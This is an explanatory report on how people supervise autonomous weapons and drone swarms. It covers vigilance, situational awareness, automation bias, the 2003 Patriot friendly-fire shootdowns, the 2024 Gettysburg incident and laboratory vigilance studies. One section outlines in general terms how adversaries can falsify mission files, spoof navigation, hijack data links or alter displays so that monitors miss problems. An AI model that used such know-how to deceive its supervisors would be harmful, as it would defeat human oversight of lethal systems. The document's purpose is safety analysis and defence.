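# Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons: Operator Vigilance and Commander Situational Awareness

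## What the supervisor of an autonomous weapon has to do

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person switches it on, can choose and attack targets with no further human action. The US military uses roughly this definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but governments have never agreed on a common one. Human oversight of such a weapon means people choose where, when and against what to use it, watch it while it works, and stop it if it goes wrong.

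Supervision can fail because the supervisor is inattentive, or because an attentive supervisor is given false information. Psychologists have mostly studied the first problem and security engineers the second, but people who supervise weapons face both at once.

### One operator and six drones

Suppose an operator sits in a parked truck at two in the morning, watching six armed drones. Each drone carries a mission file, preloaded instructions that set its route, search area, time limits, permitted target types and rules for aborting. A radio data link carries commands from the truck to the drones and reports back. The operator has a map with six icons, a camera picture from one drone at a time, and a column of status lights. The commander who authorised the mission is at a headquarters some way off, with other work to do, and sees a summary display of six green tiles and a clock.

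The scale of this invented scenario is plausible. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, makes software that lets drones divide targets among themselves and cuts the crew for a mission from nine people to three. Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) describes the human pilots' remaining role as hands-off and supervisory. One Ukrainian unit typically launches three drones at a time and others have launched eight, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory, worked with industry to deliver a swarm of eight drones for tasks such as reconnaissance, and the British Army has spent eight weeks experimenting with it.

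In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a competition, worth up to $100 million, for software that turns a commander's spoken or typed intent into orders for a whole fleet of unmanned vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) quotes the general leading the effort as saying that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the aim is to put one operator in charge of many different vehicles, and that evaluators are checking in live tests whether each entry reduces that operator's workload.

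Estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle vary widely. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, cites a 2007 study that put the ceiling at five, but says one person can control 100 drones today. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes an experiment with simulated cruise missiles in which operators' performance and situational awareness fell significantly when they managed 16 missiles instead of 8 or 12. These figures measure different things. One person with a good planning app can launch a hundred drones, but oversight depends on knowing what each of them is doing ten minutes later, which is much harder.

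### Supervisory control and the loop

The operator's work in the truck is supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, watching it and stepping in when needed, instead of steering it directly. The idea came from spaceflight, where signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours and nobody on the ground can steer it moment by moment. The engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed dividing control between the people on the ground and the computers on board. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army primer on air defence, describe the result as a chain. The operator interacts with one computer, which interacts with a second, which runs the machine. In normal operation, the operator never interacts directly with the second computer. Everything the operator in the truck knows about a drone has therefore passed through two computers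 and a radio link.

Sheridan listed five jobs that stay with the person: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. For the six drones, somebody did the planning and instructing in the afternoon by writing and loading the mission files. The supervisor spends the night monitoring. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) point out in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* that the need for monitoring and intervening depends on the quality of the planning and instruction, so careless work in the afternoon makes the supervisor's job harder at night.

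Military writers classify weapons by the person's role in the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. A drone that finds a vehicle, for example, waits for the operator's approval before attacking. With a human on the loop, the drone attacks unless the operator stops it. With the human out of the loop, it attacks without needing further human action.

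A drone with an operator "in the loop" needs approval to fire, whereas one with an operator "on the loop" fires unless the operator vetoes it, even if the operator has fallen asleep. The US Patriot air-defence missile, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, can work either way. In its automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, according to Cummings and colleagues.

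Labels such as "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe human control only at the moment of attack. Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone picked its own target and bombed it in 2026, but a person had shaped the strike beforehand by drawing the map the drone relied on. The label can also change in mid-flight without anyone deciding to change it. An operator on the loop who looks away or loses the data link is out of the loop until they look back or the link is restored.

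### What the operator and the commander each need to know

The operator has to notice, diagnose and intervene. If one drone's icon moves outside its search area, the operator first has to see it and then work out why. The cause could be a strong wind, a detour that the mission file allows, a navigation fault or tampering. The diagnosis determines whether the operator should wait, recall the drone or abort its mission. If the fault lies in the drone's own estimate of its position, ordering it back to a point on the map may send it somewhere worse.

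The commander, by contrast, has to know whether the mission still matches the intent behind it. All six drones may be following their files perfectly after refugees have moved onto the road or friendly troops have advanced further than planned, and nothing on board will reveal that the mission is out of date. US policy also uses intent as its measure. It requires weapons to complete their attacks in a way consistent with "commander and operator intentions", or else to break off or ask the operator.

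The commander also has to know whether the operator is fit to supervise. This includes knowing how long the operator has been on watch, how many drones they are responsible for, and whether they understand what they are seeing. A display of six green tiles describes the drones but not the operator. Cummings and colleagues list operator monitoring as one of ten unsolved problems of supervisory control in networked warfare.

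### Alertness, understanding and deference

Three ideas recur in research on this job, and people often run them together.

Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare, unpredictable events over a long watch. As the watch goes on, people detect fewer events or respond more slowly, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Hawley and colleagues cite studies in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch a source for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Designers often respond by making operators keep a log, but this works poorly because people can write entries without taking in what they mean. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the expectation of sustained vigilance unreasonable. In the truck, vigilance has failed if drone four's icon sits outside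 the boundary for six minutes, in plain view, and the operator does not notice it.

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situational awareness, or knowing what is going on, into three levels: perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For drone four, this means seeing that it has left its area, realising that it is following a vehicle, and foreseeing that it will reach a road full of civilian traffic in four minutes. An alert operator can fail at the second level by spotting the drift at once but mistaking it for a correction against the wind, and then going back to watching the other five drones.

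Automation bias is relying on an automated system's output more than its reliability warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, where a person does nothing because no alert came, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. An operator who is awake and correctly recognises a farm trailer in the camera picture may still let an attack go ahead because the software has labelled the trailer a rocket launcher. In a fault-diagnosis experiment that Chen and colleagues review, about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid.

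More accurate machines do not solve this problem and may make it worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a research review which found that people make more such errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. In the paper's own experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public identified a target, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than the public, so training may help. However, the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it cannot show how much they would defer to an algorithm in the fourth hour of a quiet watch.

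These failures are harder to tell apart after an accident than to define. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and the two accounts in this literature nearly contradict each other. Puscas blames a confusing display and the crew's excessive trust in the ship's Aegis combat system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. Trusting a machine too little in this way is known as algorithm aversion. Neither account blames inattention. Determining which failure occurred requires measurements of what people saw and believed at the time.

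### Hits, misses and false alarms

Measuring how well an operator monitors a drone starts with four possible outcomes. At any moment the drone either has or has not departed from its mission, and the operator either does or does not report a departure.

| | Operator reports a departure | Operator reports nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A drone has departed from its mission | Hit | Miss |
| Every drone is on its mission | False alarm | Correct rejection |

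Counting hits alone is misleading, because an operator who raised an alarm every minute would never miss anything. Psychologists therefore distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell real events from non-events, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting an event. Two operators may have the same sensitivity but very different criteria, and the one who wants less evidence will score more hits but also raise more false alarms.

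A drop in sensitivity and a rise in the criterion can both reduce hits during a watch, but they need different remedies. If sensitivity has dropped, the operator needs rest or a clearer display. If the criterion has risen, the operator may be seeing just as well as before but has become reluctant to speak up, perhaps because the commander complained about the last needless abort. Rest alone would not remove that reluctance.

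The rarity of an event is enough to raise the operator's criterion for reporting it. Suppose an operator checks each of six drones once a minute for four hours, for a total of 1,440 checks. If only one check coincides with a real departure, and the operator wrongly raises the alarm on one per cent of the rest, the watch will produce about 14 false alarms and at most one hit. Even an excellent operator will therefore be wrong nearly every time they raise the alarm, and will learn to raise it less readily.

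The same arithmetic applies to automatic alerts. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a medical treatment machine that kept halting with poorly explained error messages. Its operators got used to pressing a key to continue, dozens or even hundreds of times a day, and one of them restarted it repeatedly while it was delivering overdoses. That operator was present and responded to every message, but the messages no longer carried information.

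### Four things an adversary can corrupt

So far the operator's information has been true, even if badly presented. An adversary can falsify it or cut it off. Puscas says an interface has to support observing the weapon's status, predicting its behaviour and directing it. Different kinds of interference damage different functions, so they look very different to the operator in the truck.

The first target is the mission file. Suppose someone alters drone four's file before launch so that its search area covers a different valley. The drone flies the altered mission exactly. Its position reports are true, its link is healthy and its camera works. If the control station checks the flight against the same altered file, the tile stays green. The screen shows no conflict because the file differs only from what the commander meant. Only someone with a separate record of that intent, either a protected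 copy of the original file or a clear memory of the briefing, can find the discrepancy.

Interference with navigation leaves the file intact but corrupts the drone's position data. Jamming blocks a signal with noise and is usually easy to notice, because the drone loses its satellite fix and a warning light comes on. Spoofing feeds a system false signals that it accepts as genuine, and it can leave the display looking normal. The icon stays on the planned line because it shows the drone's calculated position, which is wrong. The operator's best clue is a mismatch between sources, such as a river in the camera picture where the map shows a road. An operator who looks only at the map will miss the mismatch, however alert they are.

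A data link problem is the easiest of the four to notice but often the hardest to diagnose. An analyst told Defense One that an enemy can jam radio channels and cut the fibre-optic cables that some robots trail. When the link fails, the icon freezes or the tile turns grey, so the operator knows that something is missing. But a hill or a dead battery produces the same grey tile as a jammer, and the operator cannot intervene while working out the cause. Ukrainska Pravda notes that drones in a swarm are less vulnerable to interference because they coordinate over short distances. This keeps the group working together but does not by itself keep the operator informed. If an intruder takes over the link instead of blocking it, the drone changes course and the station's log contains no command that would explain it.

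Finally, the sensors and displays can mislead the supervisor. If a decoy on the ground fools a drone's camera, agreement between the software and the operator doesn't confirm the target, because both are relying on the same false picture. If an intruder alters the display itself, the drone may be doing almost anything while the screen looks normal.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which a reactor core partly melted, illustrates how bad instruments can mislead attentive people. A relief valve stuck open, and the controllers had no indication of it and no gauge for the coolant level in the core. Cummings and colleagues describe how, under hundreds of alarms, the controllers settled on wrong explanations and ignored readings that did not fit.

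A commander supervising the operator is a weaker safeguard here than it seems. If the six green tiles at headquarters draw on the same data as the screen in the truck, the commander will see the same false picture in less detail. Checking that picture requires a separate source of information, such as a second drone's camera or a soldier who can see the road.

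## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Army's vigilance project

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado bomber and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter within eleven days, killing three airmen. The crews responded promptly to incorrect information on their screens, which was not the result of enemy tampering.

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van in which two people handle the firing decisions. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. The operators are in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

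### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the pilot had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but received no answer. They fired a missile in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men on board.

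Several safeguards had failed separately. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a bomber coming in to land. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that gave no warning in the cockpit, so the aircrew didn't know to follow the procedure for aircraft with a dead transponder. The battery had not loaded the second, unencrypted code that coalition aircraft also used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

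Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, puts the time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The British board of inquiry put it at about a minute, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A minute would have left some time to wait or to call the neighbouring battery, but ten seconds would have left almost none. The crew's training also discouraged delay, because the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

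### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted another check before the system fired at anything. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still track and classify targets, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as an incoming ballistic missile. At the battalion command post, the tactical director, the officer overseeing the batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only for the batteries to prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Patriot's newer interceptor,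 the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. Since there was no ballistic missile, the seeker detected White's aircraft instead.

Like the commander of the six drones, the tactical director gave orders to crews and relied largely on them to know what the weapons were doing. The director was paying attention and had not yet decided to shoot but, Hawley writes, either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or did not remember it in the heat of the moment. An order meant to ready the batteries would make them fire in that mode. A better picture of the sky might have exposed the false track, but the director still would not have known that the order would make the batteries fire.

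As a precaution, commanders had used standby to keep an automatic weapon from firing, which turned a routine preparatory order into a command to fire.

### Two wrong shots in eleven

US Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in the war, so 18 per cent of their 11 engagements were errors. Yet the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths.

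The board also counted a third incident, in which a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Nobody was hurt. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, dates the incident to 25 March and reports that it happened after a Patriot radar illuminated an F-16.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, which the board calculated as roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 sorties. When real targets are this rare, a system can be right about friendly aircraft almost every time and still aim nearly a fifth of its shots at them. The drone operator's false alarms have the same cause, but a false alarm in an automatic Patriot battery can launch a missile. Most crews would also have gone through the whole war without seeing the system make a fatal mistake, which would have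 given them little reason to doubt it.

### The dispute over blame

US Central Command cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two Patriot batteries mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary did not specify which ones. An Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and the board thought there was enough evidence after the launch to do so.

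Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it. He argued that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. When the findings came out, more than 20 months after the shootdown, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want the soldiers punished either.

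Hawley's argument about the abort is persuasive. To stop the missile, the director would have had to realise, while it was in the air, that an order to prepare had launched it and that its target wasn't real. But hindsight bias does not account for the separate finding that soldiers broke launch procedures, and without knowing which procedures they broke, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether following them would have saved White. Hawley also had a stake in the question, because he had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootdowns proved him right.

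### The Patriot Vigilance project

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked how to establish vigilance at the proper time in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The boards of inquiry had already established who did what, but Vane wanted to know how such accidents had become almost inevitable. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train. The work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project.

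The team's causal model begins with what the team called undisciplined automation. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without establishing what the rest was or whether people could do it. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and it is much easier to mistake one thing for another. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after Patriot's seeming success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

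The model next covers faults that people knew about but did not communicate. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and neither operator training nor battle procedures covered it. Training consisted largely of rote drills, so crews who were good at the drills believed they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, both in the battery's van and at the battalion command post. Hawley argues that the conditions for automation bias were all in place by the time the war began.

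This account is reconstructed from documents and interviews, so it cannot show how much each link contributed. It also fits the Tornado shootdown better than that of the F/A-18, which resulted as much from a misunderstood order as from misplaced trust in a false track. Despite the project's name, neither shootdown looks like a failure of vigilance in the strict sense, since the crews noticed the tracks and acted on them. Laboratory studies of long watches are more relevant to Vane's 23 hours and 59 minutes. Hawley took the "one minute of panic" to mean the crew's scramble to work out what was happening after the machine had done the work for hours.

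In October 2004, the team recommended that the Army redesign the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers, rather than the computer, make the firing decisions. It also recommended that the Army reconsider how much expertise crews need to operate such a lethal system. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) sets a standard for the first recommendation. It defines "positive human control" as a decision to shoot or hold fire that comes from conscious problem solving rather than simply accepting what the system recommends. Having a person press the button does not meet that standard. Hawley later complained that officials would consider the requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

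### What the Army changed

The first response came from the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units. After the second shootdown, it took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. This ended the risk to friendly aircraft but largely took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission to fire. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in force.

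A more lasting fix addressed the standby trap. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting, Weapon Safe, which holds fire as standby did but requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement.

The Army also tested a Fire Coordination Center, a larger team at the battalion command post that would take over the firing decision. The Army reasoned that two people in a van could no longer do the job alone, and it modeled the center on the combat information center on the Navy's Aegis cruisers. A larger team with more information should understand the situation better, but its members also have to talk to each other, and the Army needed to find out whether they could decide in time.

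The new center went through an operational test together with Post-Deployment Build 6, a software upgrade written to fix many of the problems of 2003. During preparations, which ran from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006, crews completed their training events without reaching the required standard. Hawley reports that in the test itself, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections.

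It is hard to tell from the test whether the Fire Coordination Center was a bad idea, because poorly trained crews would have struggled under any arrangement. The test does show that new software and a larger command post did not solve the problem by themselves. Army evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of its operators than the training standard at the time provided. Even so, the request to release the upgrade to units mostly ignored the human problems. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester made the same point about training after the last Patriot test before Hawley's 2011 article.

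### Training for surprises

*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) describes how training would have to change. It distinguishes routine expertise, which is enough when everything works as it should, from adaptive expertise, the ability to recognise that something is wrong and decide what to do about it. Hawley and Mares argue that adding the events of 2003 to the training scenarios would not be enough, because the next anomaly may look different. Operators need to learn that the system is usually right but sometimes wrong, and to avoid trusting it blindly or distrusting it entirely, which Hawley and Mares admit is difficult.

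The Army's vigilance project drew partly on more than ten years of Navy research that followed the Vincennes shootdown. The Navy concluded that situational awareness depends on deep technical and tactical knowledge. If so, a better display will not make up for an operator's lack of that knowledge.

Hawley's team then built a demonstration course with stand-alone simulators, expert instructors and deliberate practice, meaning structured exercises with feedback on performance. Soldiers from a working Patriot unit took part, and the results were positive on the team's own criteria. Units became able to acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to follow up on the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. The personnel system also worked against the reform. According to Armed Forces Journal, operators need several years of full-time work just to become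 competent, and the Army kept moving them on before they got there.

By 2017, instructors were teaching trainees how to query the system's classifications, and the chain of command had more oversight of each engagement. But Hawley found that training was not much longer, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### What Patriot soldiers find hardest

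In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators. They had them rank eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission, from 1 for the least harmful to 8 for the most.

| Problem | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to combine critical information into situational awareness | 5.6 |
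| Not understanding one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 |
| Fixating on one piece of information | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 |
| Identifying tracks when information conflicts | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Doing two crew members' jobs at once | 2.8 |

The top problem resembles what went wrong in the F/A-18 shootdown. Soldiers told the researchers that an operator may know which settings to change after a given message without knowing how the change affects the system. The soldiers disagreed about how important mode awareness was. Some dismissed it because training already covered it, while others ranked it high because a mistake could lead to friendly fire.

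Automation bias ranked second to last, although the 2004 investigation had made it central to its explanation. Most soldiers said their training had stressed the danger so heavily that they would not just defer to the computer. That may be real progress, but people are poor judges of their own biases, and the warrant officers, who are the system's technical specialists, worried about automation bias more than the others. The groups were too small for statistical comparison, and the scores measure soldiers' beliefs, which may not match their performance.

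The team used the interviews and earlier research to identify six skills a supervisor needs: crew coordination, decision-making, interpretation, situational awareness, system operation and vigilance. Vigilance is hard to teach because Patriot operators rarely monitor the system for long at home. They first practise it on deployment, when they already need it and typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a stretch. The team's seven proposals include standard measures of supervisory skill, lessons on why the system behaves as it does, and training crew members in each other's roles before deployment. The team did not test whether any of these would reduce errors.

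### Is reliable supervision too much to ask?

After 35 years, Hawley concluded that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still defends automatic firing against a saturation attack, in which too many ballistic missiles arrive at once for people to approve each shot. These positions are uncomfortable together because the weapon would run on its own just when nobody could reliably check it.

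They can be reconciled if the important decisions come earlier. A person may be unable to catch a misclassification in ten seconds, but a commander with several hours can decide whether to use automatic mode at all, against which targets, and where friendly aircraft may fly meanwhile. The Defense Science Board's ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles can guide those decisions. If nearly everything in the sky is hostile, an occasional wrong shot may be acceptable in order to stop the rest. With 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, the same error rate is much harder to accept. In 2003 the Army was using a mode built for mostly hostile skies when most of the aircraft were friendly. The board also called for safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which can be set up in advance and do not depend on anyone's reactions in the last minute.

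However, moving the decision earlier does not remove the need for awareness. Someone still has to remember which mode the commander chose, and forgetting it led to the F/A-18 shootdown.

Hawley's evidence for the broader claim is also weaker than it first appears. By his own account, the crews he watched fail were badly trained, inexperienced and soon to be reassigned. The Army never fully carried out his reforms, so there is no well-trained Patriot force for comparison, and nobody can say how much of the failure came from human limits and how much from poor preparation. Hawley himself cites air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines as places where people stay reliable in complex, unpredictable conditions. His evidence supports the narrower conclusion that designers should not assume a weapon's operator will catch its mistakes.

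### The Red Sea in 2024

Choosing a mode based on what is in the sky is harder when missiles and friendly aircraft arrive together. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, hours after US aircraft struck Houthi targets in Yemen, the Houthis fired drones and missiles at a US carrier group in the Red Sea. The cruiser Gettysburg then fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first jet's crew survived by ejecting before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

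The Navy has published a redacted version of its investigation, and much of it resembles the Tornado case. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing too, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles, and investigators concluded that the captain had low situational awareness and that the team could not help restore it. After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", almost five minutes passed without the battle watch captain ordering a ceasefire.

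The captain decided to fire, so this was not a mode error like the F/A-18 case of 2003. The Gettysburg had the kind of combat information center that the Army had used as its model for Patriot. The people there did not correct the captain, which U.S. Fleet Forces Command lists as a lack of "forceful backup". The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, so the crews had little chance to practise together. More people at the command post will not help much if they share the same false belief or do not speak up.

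This time the Navy blamed both the commander and the system. Investigators found that the captain's decision was neither responsible nor prudent, but added that action at multiple levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved the captain, spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software and started 15 training initiatives.

Two friendly-fire cases from 2026 cannot yet be compared in this way. Ynetnews' *'Like getting hit by lightning twice'* reports that Kuwait's air force shot down three US F-15Es in the opening days of the war with Iran. Aydogan (2026) cites an account in *US F-15E pilot shot down above Iran had survived earlier downing* in which a Kuwaiti fighter, not a ground battery, shot down at least one of them. On 4 December an F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Two days later, Slayton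 (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that the full investigation was still under way.

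## Vigilance experiments with simulated drone control

The Patriot shootdowns show what can go wrong in General Vane's "one minute of panic", but they show less about how the preceding 23 hours and 59 minutes affect a crew. Psychologists have studied that quieter part of the job since the Second World War, and some have more recently used simulated drones.

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his laboratory version of the task, in which people watched a clock hand move in regular jumps against a plain white background and reported the occasional double jump. Detections dropped steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025),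 a history of the research since then, adds that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

### Seeing less or reporting less

Mackworth counted detections, which fall both when sensitivity drops and when the criterion rises. Researchers separate the two with a pair of formulas, in which d' (pronounced "d prime") stands for sensitivity and c for the criterion:

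d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the hit rate, the share of real events that the watcher reports. F is the false alarm rate, the share of non-events that the watcher reports. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A larger d' means better sensitivity. A larger c means the watcher is more reluctant to report, and a c of zero means no bias toward or against reporting.

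Suppose an operator starts the night with 90 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms, which gives a d' of 2.56 and a c of 0. Some hours later the hit rate has dropped to 75 per cent. The false-alarm rate at that point helps to explain the drop.

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the watch | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Later, if the operator has mainly become reluctant to report | 75% | 4% | 2.43 | 0.54 |
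| Later, if the operator has become worse at telling events apart | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |
| Later, if the operator looks away for a sixth of the time | 75% | 8.3% | 2.06 | 0.35 |

If false alarms have fallen to 4 per cent, the operator can still tell a straying drone from a normal one almost as well as before, but is much less willing to report a straying one. If false alarms have risen to 25 per cent, the operator has become worse at telling them apart. Looking away is harder to identify. An operator who misses a sixth of the watch, but otherwise performs as well as at the start, gets a lower sensitivity score (d') and a higher response criterion (c), even though neither changed while the operator was looking. Klein and Feltmate suspect that such lapses explain some of the losses of sensitivity reported in the literature.

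Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether people miss more signals over time because they become less sensitive to them or because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. By the late 1970s most of the evidence pointed to a stricter criterion, though sensitivity (d') occasionally fell by about 20 per cent. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions then found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them. Newer studies again give more support to a stricter criterion. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a recent study that found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention. They also describe later studies using the same method, which confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses. For someone supervising drones, reluctance to report a signal and lapses of attention are therefore better-established dangers than a loss of sensitivity.

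The formulas need plenty of events, but a real watch rarely has many. If a single drone strays all night, the hit rate is either 0 or 100 per cent, and z is infinite for both. Similarly, Sibley, Coyne and Morrison (2014) point out in *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems* that while a drone is in transit or circling over a target, the operator does nothing for long periods that would yield a reaction time or an accuracy score. Experimenters can add events to get enough data, but then the watch is no longer quiet. Otherwise they must measure something else, such as where people look or how their bodies respond.

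### Four hours with four vehicles

In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Hart (2010) deliberately kept participants' workload low. For four hours, each participant supervised four simulated vehicles: a boat, an aeroplane and two helicopters, one of them armed. The software planned routes and followed targets, while the participant decided where to search, labelled each target as hostile, unknown or friendly, and approved every missile launch.

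The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and only four targets appeared during the mission, one per hour. The software prompted participants to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. Participants sat three to a room, each running a separate mission, with snacks, phones, books and a spare screen for browsing the internet. They received $125, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card. Hart tested 39 people, but only 30 records were complete because of software failures. The participants' average age was 23, and 43 per cent had military experience.

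The researchers filmed the participants and classified how attentive they were at each moment. On average, they gave the mission their full attention for 34 per cent of the time, divided their attention for 22 per cent, for example by eating while watching the screen, and ignored the mission for 44 per cent. One participant slept for nearly half an hour. Full attention declined until the third hour and then levelled off.

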